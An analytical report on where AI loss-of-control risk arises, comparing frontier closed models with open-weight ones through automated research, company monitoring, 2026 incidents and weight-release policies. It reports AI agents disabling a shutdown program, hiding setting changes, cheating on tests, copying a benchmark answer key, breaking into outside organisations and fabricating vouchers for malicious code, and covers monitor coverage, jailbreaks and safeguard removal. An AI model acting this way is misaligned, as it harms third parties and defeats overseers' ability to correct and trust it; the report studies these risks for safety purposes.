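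All these figures are self-reported by the companies, and some of the more impressive ones are only staff opinion. Anthropic has also said it found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress, though there could be a smaller one.

Outside reviewers have been sceptical of how companies use such evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk from automated research because its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR found the conclusion inadequately supported, partly because AI could speed research up substantially before it replaces anyone. A survey like this could therefore miss the early stages of research automation.

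Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares AI's judgement with people's on decisions about what to do next in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, Claude models from 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This bears on the hope that research will stay slow because only people have good judgement about what to try next, though choosing well at individual steps is easier than running a research programme.

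Forecasters disagree less than they seem to, because they are predicting different events. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen without tripling the growth rate if a shortage of chips limited progress. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, also separates the two questions. It reports good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but much less understanding of how far it would accelerate AI.

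### Oversight inside the leading companies

To be useful, research agents need enough access to edit code, start training runs and read the results. An agent working against its operators might use that access to plant a flaw in the next model or falsify a safety test. Proponents of the frontier view closely link loss of control to automated research for this reason.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies'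 security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

The study is more independent than the companies' own figures, but not fully independent. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and each could ask METR to remove private details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither firmly supported nor important to its conclusions.

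People review very little of what these agents do. Anthropic passes every action through an automated monitor, which analysed about a billion decisions in August and blocked around 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flags some 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those. Whether that is enough depends on how well the automated systems select the 50.

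Even so, the strongest model might not be the first to escape control, because escape also depends on oversight. A small firm that runs a downloaded agent without monitoring it could lose control of a system that Anthropic would have stopped. Defenders of the frontier view can reply that a weaker system would do less damage and be easier to shut down. This makes the first *catastrophic* loss of control more likely at the frontier, but the first loss of control of any kind could still happen elsewhere.

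### From first to only

Even if the frontier view is right up to this point, open-weight models reach the same abilities some months later. The danger then stays at the frontier only if the first case decides the outcome, if the world has prepared by the time later systems arrive, or if followers lack the necessary compute.

The first case could be decisive if nobody ever regains control of the system, or if one company gets so far ahead that it can dictate what others build. The feedback loop might turn a modest lead into one that large. With r = 2 from the table, suppose a follower is on the same path as the leader, six months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, the follower's software is about two-thirds as efficient as the leader's. When the leader completes its seventh, a little over three years in, the follower's is one-seventh as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues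 warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power.

At r = 0.5, though, the follower steadily gains on the leader, and the best current estimate for the whole loop is below the level needed for acceleration. The calculation also ignores what followers can learn from the leader's outputs and publications. An escape need not be decisive either. If rogue agents can start operating but can't make themselves robust, as METR found in early 2026, the first escape may end in a shutdown, and the next could involve a model that anyone can download.

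A lagging company with a good automated research agent could catch up sooner, leaving others less time before the same capability spreads. Google DeepMind's safety policy, quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), describes the risk as misuse of models that speed up AI progress, leading to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

Hopes that the world will be prepared depend on the leading developers making good use of their lead of some months. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also do safety research, secure critical infrastructure and build defences against dangerous agents, but it writes that it cannot assume safety will keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026, though it calls the estimate conservative and notes that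 some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

Much of what the leading developers learn may not reach others, either. A better monitor protects the people who install it, and nobody can make the users of a downloaded model install one. The first warning sign may well occur inside a company that doesn't want to publicise it, and a government can't prepare for a sign it never hears about. This matters more the longer companies keep their strongest systems private.

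Compute is the strongest of the three barriers, at least for automated research, because running it at scale takes a data centre. But some companies that publish weights have large data centres, and any fixed level of capability gets easier to reach over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute expanded its own stock at that rate, it could reach the leader's present capability in about a year.

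By then the leader would have moved further ahead, so compute could keep a runaway research lead at the frontier. That lead offers much less protection if systems become hard to control at some fixed level of ability, because followers will reach that level too. An escaped agent also needs far less hardware than a laboratory does. A model the size of Kimi K3 could run on a little over twenty chips.

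## What loss-of-control incidents show about where they occur

If control fails first at the frontier, the earliest serious incidents should involve the most capable closed models, and in 2026 most of them did. But nearly all of them happened during tests. As far as anyone has reported, people regained control every time, so none counts as a loss of control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use. They look more like the early stages of one. An agent did something its operators did not want, and sometimes kept doing it for days before anyone noticed.

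### Closed models

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the model repository Hugging Face. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test awarded points. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, having analysed it with an open-weight model after running into the safeguards on American models. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report.

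On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Meta then reported a case of its own, but accounts differ on how serious it was. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) counts Meta's model among those that hacked real companies, while Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* says only that some of the American models interacted with outside systems.

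The best-documented case is in a government report, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). During an evaluation, seven models attempted hacking challenges in simulated networks over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's volunteer maintainer refused the code. Another member of the public opened a malicious file, but used an isolated machine because they suspected what it was. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

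AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full ability. Some of the instructions contained mistakes that made the task look impossible by permitted means. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

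AISI's figures allow a rough comparison between models:

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the other five models had misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, about nine of their runs would have included misbehavior. The concentration of misbehavior in one very capable model supports the frontier view, but it is weaker evidence than it would be if the runs had been independent. One agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have made others more likely. AISI says most of the 19 actions arose from one sustained line of activity.

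### Open-weight models, and one case that may be either

In August 2026, many headlines announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test. The government had not run that test. Frontier Security, an American company, carried it out independently with software that AISI gives away, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. (AISI and CAISI's July assessment of Kimi K3 was a separate exercise.)

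Frontier tested how well Kimi K3 could solve defensive security problems inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world. Someone had left the sandbox's outgoing internet connection open. Kimi K3 found the connection and used it to download the benchmark's answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site, then used those answers in the test. It did not attack anyone. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the dispute that followed, in which Frontier called the gap a leak and AISI held that users of its software are responsible for the settings.

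This test doesn't support the claim by Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, that the lack of guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". Copying an answer key shows poor restraint but takes little hacking skill, and UK AISI / CAISI had just found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking. Frontier's researchers expected other strong models with similar access to take the same shortcut, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. If they are right, the incident reveals little about Kimi K3 in particular.

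The October tests of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 were more systematic. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 kinds of test on the model. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania* describes the one that attracted the most attention. While working through a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer, the model received a message that starting the next problem would trigger a shutdown program, which it was able to alter. It disabled the shutdown in 39% of runs, but in only 2.56% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

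Fangcun does not take this as proof that the model wanted to survive. An agent told to solve every problem may treat a shutdown as one more obstacle, and a warning alone doesn't make clear which instruction comes first. Other results are harder to explain by ambiguous instructions. In one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone. In others, it changed settings to get around a restriction and then restored them, so a later inspection might have found nothing.

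DeepSeek's model did better than its predecessors on several tests, but The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that it often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. It may behave differently in ordinary use. Fangcun tested the model through DeepSeek's own service, so the results don't show how it behaves after someone has downloaded and modified it.

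Tencent's case involved live websites. From 28 September to 8 October, agents on its cloud service made 2,818 recorded attempts to get information from Amap, a mapping service owned by Alibaba, such as which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. When Amap blocked them, they looked for other ways to get access. Most attempts failed, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. A few got real data with an access key that another company had accidentally published, and TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (2026) notes that nobody knows who paid for those requests.

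An informal research group called Swarmchasers discovered the agents and published a report. Two days later, Tencent confirmed that it had been using the agents to evaluate "third-party models". It said the activity did not come from its own Hunyuan models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. Tencent did not say which models were involved, so people who cite the case as a failure of Chinese open-weight models are guessing.

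| Model | Open or closed | Who ran it | Test or real use | Harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Closed | OpenAI | Test | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI later traced it |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Closed | Anthropic and a testing partner | Test | Breaches of three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it |
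| A Meta model | Closed | Meta and a testing partner | Test | Accounts differ | Meta disclosed it |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | AISI | Test | None found | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |
| Kimi K3 | Open | Frontier Security | Test | None outside the test | Frontier published it |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | Open | Fangcun AI, through DeepSeek's service | Test | None, in a simulation | Fangcun published it |
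| Undisclosed | Unknown | Tencent | Test on live websites | Some data taken, possibly at a third party's expense | Outside researchers found it |

The table leaves out a few cases with less publicly available detail. Reuters mentions an Anthropic agent that filed a false homicide tip and an OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached a government health portal.

### Why counting cases cannot settle it

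All the known break-ins in the table involve closed models, and the two open-weight cases did no outside harm. But the count depends heavily on who was looking for incidents and where, so it doesn't establish that the frontier view is right.

In July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese companies did not mean they had had no failures. Meta disclosed one within weeks, so a count made in July would have shown none for Meta.

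China may have had more incidents than have been published. Business Standard's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 200 documents. The review found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits, but no evidence that any had independently escaped to the internet or evaded shutdown. Kimi K3 had reached GitHub by then, so the reviewers presumably did not count using an open connection as an escape. Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they meet such incidents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said instead that incidents in China might not be publicly reported.

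The leading closed developers also run far more agents, which gives rare behaviour more chances to appear. Suppose an agent goes badly wrong once in 10,000 runs. A company with 30,000 agents, as Anthropic had in August, has a 95% chance of at least one such failure if each agent does a single run. A researcher who tries a downloaded model 100 times has a 1% chance of seeing one. The company would look much more dangerous even if both were using models with the same tendencies.

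Several incidents may also share a cause that has little to do with the models. Business Standard attributes the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to misconfigurations by the same testing partner, Irregular. If that is right, the three escapes partly reflect one organisation's mistake and are not fully independent evidence. Hacking tests also make trouble more likely than office tasks, such as sorting invoices, would with the same model, because testers give agents difficult targets and often remove safeguards.

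The largest gap in the incident record is private use of open-weight models. When someone's downloaded agent breaks into another computer, no developer is watching and the user has good reason to stay quiet. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke observed in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* that loosely organised hobbyists uncover much of this behaviour, and quoted Swarmchasers' warning that there are probably more undiscovered groups of agents across the internet. Some of those could be running on open-weight models, and others could belong to OpenAI customers.

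### Tendency, containment and damage

A better test of the frontier view looks at what produces the harm:

expected harm = number of runs × chance of misbehaviour per run × chance that nobody stops it in time × damage if nobody does

The frontier view is mainly that a more capable agent can do more damage before anyone stops it, and the incidents favour this claim. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations, whereas Tencent's agents mostly failed to get past a mapping website. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Reuters that the Chinese cases showed the same warning signs as the American ones "in less capable systems".

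Schneier disagrees in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, arguing that many models could have done what OpenAI's did, because a smaller model with a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work) can equal a frontier model. He cites the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced Mythos's results at finding software flaws with a smaller, cheaper model. But finding a flaw is only part of a break-in, and Kimi K3, another of his examples, built no complete exploit in the July assessment. By mid-August GLM-5.3 could build one, which made his argument look considerably stronger.

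A tendency to misbehave, by contrast, does not seem confined to the frontier. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to its goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate did not rise steadily across the OpenAI models, though differences this small could be chance. METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Whether open-weight models are worse is unclear from either set of figures, because AISI's rates cover only closed models and METR's tasks were different from Frontier's or Fangcun's.

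Instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. One clear sentence of instruction cut DeepSeek's rate of interference with the shutdown program by a factor of about 15. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Careless instructions from an operator can therefore make a fairly well-behaved model misbehave, whoever holds the weights.

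Publishing a model's weights should matter most to the chance of stopping an agent in time, but closed developers have a poor record of stopping agents in time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the alert, but the misbehaviour had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring caught it, because nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. OpenAI says AISI told it about GPT-5.6 Sol's part on 3 August, six days after the alert. Asking the agents would not have helped much, since AISI found in its work on cheating that models did not reliably admit to it.

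Closed developers can cut off access once they detect misbehaviour, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this for downloaded copies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an open-weight agent does a tenth of the damage of a frontier one when it misbehaves, and both misbehave equally often. If a closed developer misses 1% of serious misbehaviour and the typical private user misses 50%, the open-weight agent causes five times as much expected harm per run. If the private user misses only 5%, it causes half as much. The comparison depends on these miss rates, which nobody has measured.

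### The claim by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI released *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It sets out how developers should manage the risks of publishing the weights of very capable models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but deliberately leave out loss of control, because they see "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates" it compared with keeping a model closed. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

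This is a fair description of the public record. The claim is about what publishing a model's weights adds, and neither open-weight case in the table tests that. A closed model could have used the same open connection that Kimi K3 did, and Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model on DeepSeek's own service. Z.ai has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the incidents so far don't contradict it.

The scarcity of evidence of harm is a weak reason for leaving the danger out, though. Tse and colleagues themselves write that developers cannot see how people use published weights, so such evidence would be scarce whether or not publication increased harm. If each incident among private users had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would still be a 60% chance that none of ten incidents had become public.

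Tse and colleagues' own list of accidents also includes ways that publishing a model could make it harder to control. Ordinary retraining can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. A flaw in a widely used model, such as an ability to fool monitoring, can spread to everything built on it, and a fix helps only those who install it. Tse and colleagues file these problems under other headings, but an agent that has lost its safety training and can fool its monitor is a good candidate for loss of control. The framework also adopts "red lines" for loss of control from an earlier document by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. These are outcomes that developers must treat as unacceptable.

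Researchers could test the claim by running the same model under a developer's monitoring and then the way small companies typically run downloaded agents, and comparing how often somebody stops it in time. Websites could also supply evidence from real use, because an agent's requests leave traces there even if its owner reports nothing. Swarmchasers found Tencent's agents from such traces but could not tell which models had sent the requests.

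## What happens to safeguards when weights are published

A company that runs a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and also checks who is using it and for what. Once the weights are published, people can run the model without those checks, and anyone with enough skill can undo the training.

### The controls one by one

Input and output filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that read each request and answer and block those that look dangerous. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but users can leave them off. Tse and colleagues still see some value in them because they prevent accidental misuse, deter people with little skill and give companies that build on the model a starting point.

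Account bans don't stop someone who runs a model on their own machine, because they don't need an account. Bans still partly work for models as large as Kimi K3, because most people have to rent access from a hosting company, which can check customers' identities and ban those who misuse the model. However, an attacker can look for a host that does neither.

Monitoring has the same weakness, and only indirect substitutes are available. The developer can study how people abuse similar closed models and watch for modified versions that people share openly. It can also hide a marker in the weights to identify later copies, but Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat such markers with some effort.

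*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models to show how publishing weights affects a developer's ability to patch or withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

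Refusal training is the only control on the list that remains when a model's weights are published, because it consists of changes to the weights. It can fail even if nobody modifies the weights further. In September 2025, CAISI sent overtly malicious requests to DeepSeek's R1-0528 using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around refusals. The model complied with 94% of them, while the American models in the same test complied with 8%. DeepSeek has replaced R1-0528 several times since, so the figure is a poor guide to its current models.

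Modification is the bigger problem. Casper and colleagues write that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them burdensome. They report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Some developers of closed models also let customers retrain them through a service, and researchers have broken safeguards that way, but the developer can monitor that service and shut it down.

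Most users could not retrain a large model to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the model developer's, and point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and post the result for everyone else. The difficulty of removing safeguards therefore protects the public only until the first person succeeds and shares the result. If only one in a million downloads of gpt-oss-120b went to someone able and willing to do this, 3 million downloads a month would still include three such people.

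Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Testing a larger model as released is therefore less informative about what a modified copy could do.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Users can't restore a skill that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues explain that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, the first stage, in which they learn from trillions of tokens of text, and that removing knowledge afterwards has proved difficult. A developer can instead filter the text before training starts.

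In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering out text related to biological weapons before training makes a model harder to misuse. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filtering. They then retrained the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed, as an attacker might, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, about as much text as two thousand books. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining, and outperformed defences added after training by more than a factor of ten. They did no worse at unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

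This makes filtering one of the most durable protections available for open weights. But it has important limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example by connecting it to a search tool. Filtering limits what the model knows and leaves its ability to read and reason intact.
- The models in the experiment were small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.
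- Results vary. OpenAI's researchers found that filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Developers often don't say how much text they removed, which makes it hard to find out why one attempt worked and another failed.
- Mistakes are expensive. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter missed something, and would then have to start again.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work when the developer removes text on an entire scientific or engineering field, but not for narrow scientific topics or for attitudes such as a willingness to refuse. Hacking is particularly hard to filter out because a defender looking for a flaw in a program needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker, and a model with none of it would also be worse at ordinary programming. Filtering, the best available method, therefore suits biology much better than cyberattacks,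 although the clearest test evidence that open-weight models are catching up comes from cyberattacks.

### Making a model harder to change

Another approach tries to make the finished model resist retraining, without changing the training data. During training, the developer simulates attacks that retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that these attacks make little progress. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards of this kind that survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining.

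Such defences have fared poorly against later attacks. A related method, unlearning, trains a model to lose specific knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it, and that researchers defeated leading methods by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, withstood training on hundreds of millions of tokens about the dangerous subject.

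Tests can also make these defences look more durable than they are. A developer that tries three attacks that all fail has learned little about whether a different attack would work, and it can't respond to a new one after publication. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Modular training, a newer idea, arranges pre-training so that the model learns a selected capability mostly in a separate part of the network. The developer can then publish the rest and keep that part for vetted users, such as biologists working on vaccines. This would avoid depriving everybody of the knowledge, as filtering does, but it works only if little of the capability leaks into the published part. Tse and colleagues say researchers have so far demonstrated it only at small scale.

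### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Because anyone can modify an open-weight model, a developer needs to know how dangerous it could become if someone modified it to cause harm. OpenAI tried to find out before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it web access and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on practice hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields.

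Zhang notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that on one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's frontier closed model. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

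OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model might slightly increase the biological capability available in open-weight models but would not substantially advance it. That conclusion depended on the open-weight models others had already released. If gpt-oss had achieved the same scores a year earlier, before R1-0528 and Kimi K2 existed, it would have been a much larger advance.

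The exercise is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the risk from gpt-oss, because far more capable open-weight models have appeared since. The method remains more relevant, and Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before any developer publishes weights. But existing tests can show only that a system is dangerous, not that it is safe, as the machine learning researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 (quoted by Zhang). OpenAI's researchers might also have missed a technique that somebody else finds later, and a developer with less money will search less thoroughly.

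### Chinese developers begin to hold back

The companies behind the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their release decisions now matter more than OpenAI's. Political support for openness remains strong. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. But the article suggests that limits might be necessary.

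A Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, cites an October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6% of the models, or about 31, had published safety test results. That is less alarming if most of the others were small or narrow, but it left outsiders with little evidence about their safety. According to the report, Chinese regulation had mostly dealt with public online services inside the country, and companies treated publishing weights abroad as research and a way to catch up with American rivals. In September, a Chinese standards committee officially warned for the first time that the most capable models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down.

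According to the same report, Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. Once someone has the weights, how long the reduction lasts depends on how the company achieved it. If the company changed only the last stages of training, another well-equipped team could probably train the skill back in. Z.ai says it gave GLM-5.3 its exploit-building skill through post-training alone, and restoring a skill should not be harder than adding it for the first time.

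Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai helped to write, gives developers a way to decide between publishing and withholding. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified copies | Publishes the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with additional protections | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted users or an online service |
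| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release |

The framework also sets a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones. A level of hacking skill that is tolerable behind filters and account checks may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can download.

Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened access more widely through its service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company could have stopped at any stage before publication. Once the weights were public, it could no longer recall a model that could build complete exploits, so staging delayed access to that capability for some time but did not permanently prevent it.

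### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy goes further in one respect, by naming conditions under which the company will withhold a model's weights. It also covers DeepSeek's own website and API, which the company assesses separately.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, describes how the 12-page document works. For each of the four dangers it covers, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in the planned form of release reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier. A model below the strongest open-weight model is L1, and DeepSeek may publish it. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model is L2, and one at or above the frontier is L3.

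At L2, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to a red line (an unacceptable outcome) and consider releasing the model in stages. It must also apply strict protections, preferably ones that still work after publication, and get approval from a company ethics committee. At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless its analysis documents a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

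Any model that DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested without the filters that protect its online service, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This is a substantial improvement on testing only the protected service, because it gives a much better idea of what people will download. But a worst-case test also involves retraining the model to make it more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because an attacker could do the same to a DeepSeek model.

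The weakest part of the policy is who enforces it. The ethics committee has at least seven members, and 刘 reports that they come from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts joining when necessary. The safety margin required at L3 has to appear in internal records, so the public can't check how large it is. The Bulgarian report quotes the document as saying that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and international discussion that is still at an early stage.

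DeepSeek allows some outside scrutiny. With every model, it promises to publish the reasons for its decision and a summary of its test results, including any external tests. It also commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of V4-Pro, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. It is still unknown whether DeepSeek would accept a large commercial loss to follow its own policy, because doing so only becomes expensive when it has a frontier model that its customers badly want.

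### Limits that move with the competition

DeepSeek defines its tiers by comparison with other companies' models. Let *c* be a model's ability in one dangerous field, *O* the ability of the strongest open-weight model on that day and *F* the frontier:

L1: c < O  
L2: O ≤ c < F  
L3: c ≥ F

As other developers release better models, *O* and *F* rise, so a model whose ability has not changed drops from L3 to L2 and eventually to L1. An absolute limit would instead set a fixed level *A* and forbid publication whenever c ≥ A, whatever other developers had released.

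The events of 2026 show how quickly a tier can change. Imagine a model that could just manage to build one of the 41 browser exploits in ExploitBench on its own, and assume that its other hacking skills were in line with that. DeepSeek's policy did not exist until December, but applying it to earlier dates gives these results:

| Date | What other models could do | DeepSeek's tier | Absolute limit on building complete exploits |
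|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | No released model could build a complete exploit on its own | L3 | Withhold |
| July 2026 | Leading American models built 20 on average, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 built none | L2 | Withhold |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3, with public weights, could build complete exploits | L1, if GLM-5.3 was better at it | Withhold |

In eight months the model would have gone from the strictest tier to the most permissive, while remaining exactly as useful to an attacker.

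The argument for this design is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk. Once attackers can download GLM-5.3, withholding a weaker model does little to stop them, and it deprives hospitals and researchers of something useful. A company that keeps to an absolute limit may end up withholding what everyone already has. Someone must also choose *A*, and a level that looks alarming one year may look harmless the next, after defenders have fixed the weaknesses that models at that level exposed.

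The relative design has a different problem in that it lets the least cautious publisher set the limit for everyone else. If any company publishes a very dangerous open-weight model, *O* rises sharply, and DeepSeek may release anything slightly weaker under L1. According to 程, red-line analysis begins only at L2. A model could therefore cross a red line without receiving that analysis, because another company's model had already crossed it. DeepSeek says it won't release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable. That rule could block such a model, but only if DeepSeek's ordinary tests reveal the problem.

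A model weaker than the best open-weight model can also add risk. It might run on far cheaper hardware, or lack a refusal behavior that nobody had yet removed from the stronger model. Small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up too. DeepSeek's assessments have to record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one, which is a sensible precaution if the committee gives both real weight.

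The frontier's speed also matters. 刘 reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If the leading companies slow down for such reasons and DeepSeek does not, *F* stands still while *c* rises, and DeepSeek's models reach L3 sooner. A pause at the frontier would therefore tighten DeepSeek's limit on publishing weights, and a race would loosen it. This is the opposite of what defenders need, because a race leaves them less time to prepare for each new capability.

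Tse and colleagues suggest a better basis for changing a limit over time. In their framework, whether a capability crosses the threshold depends on how well society can withstand its misuse. A developer following this rule could publish a hacking model once software owners had fixed the flaws it could exploit, but would keep withholding help with a biological weapon as long as no good defence existed, even if a competitor had already released something similar. Measuring society's resilience is much harder than reading a ranking of models, which may be why DeepSeek chose the ranking. But the ranking measures how DeepSeek compares with its competitors, and the release of a stronger model doesn't make a hospital with unpatched computers any safer.

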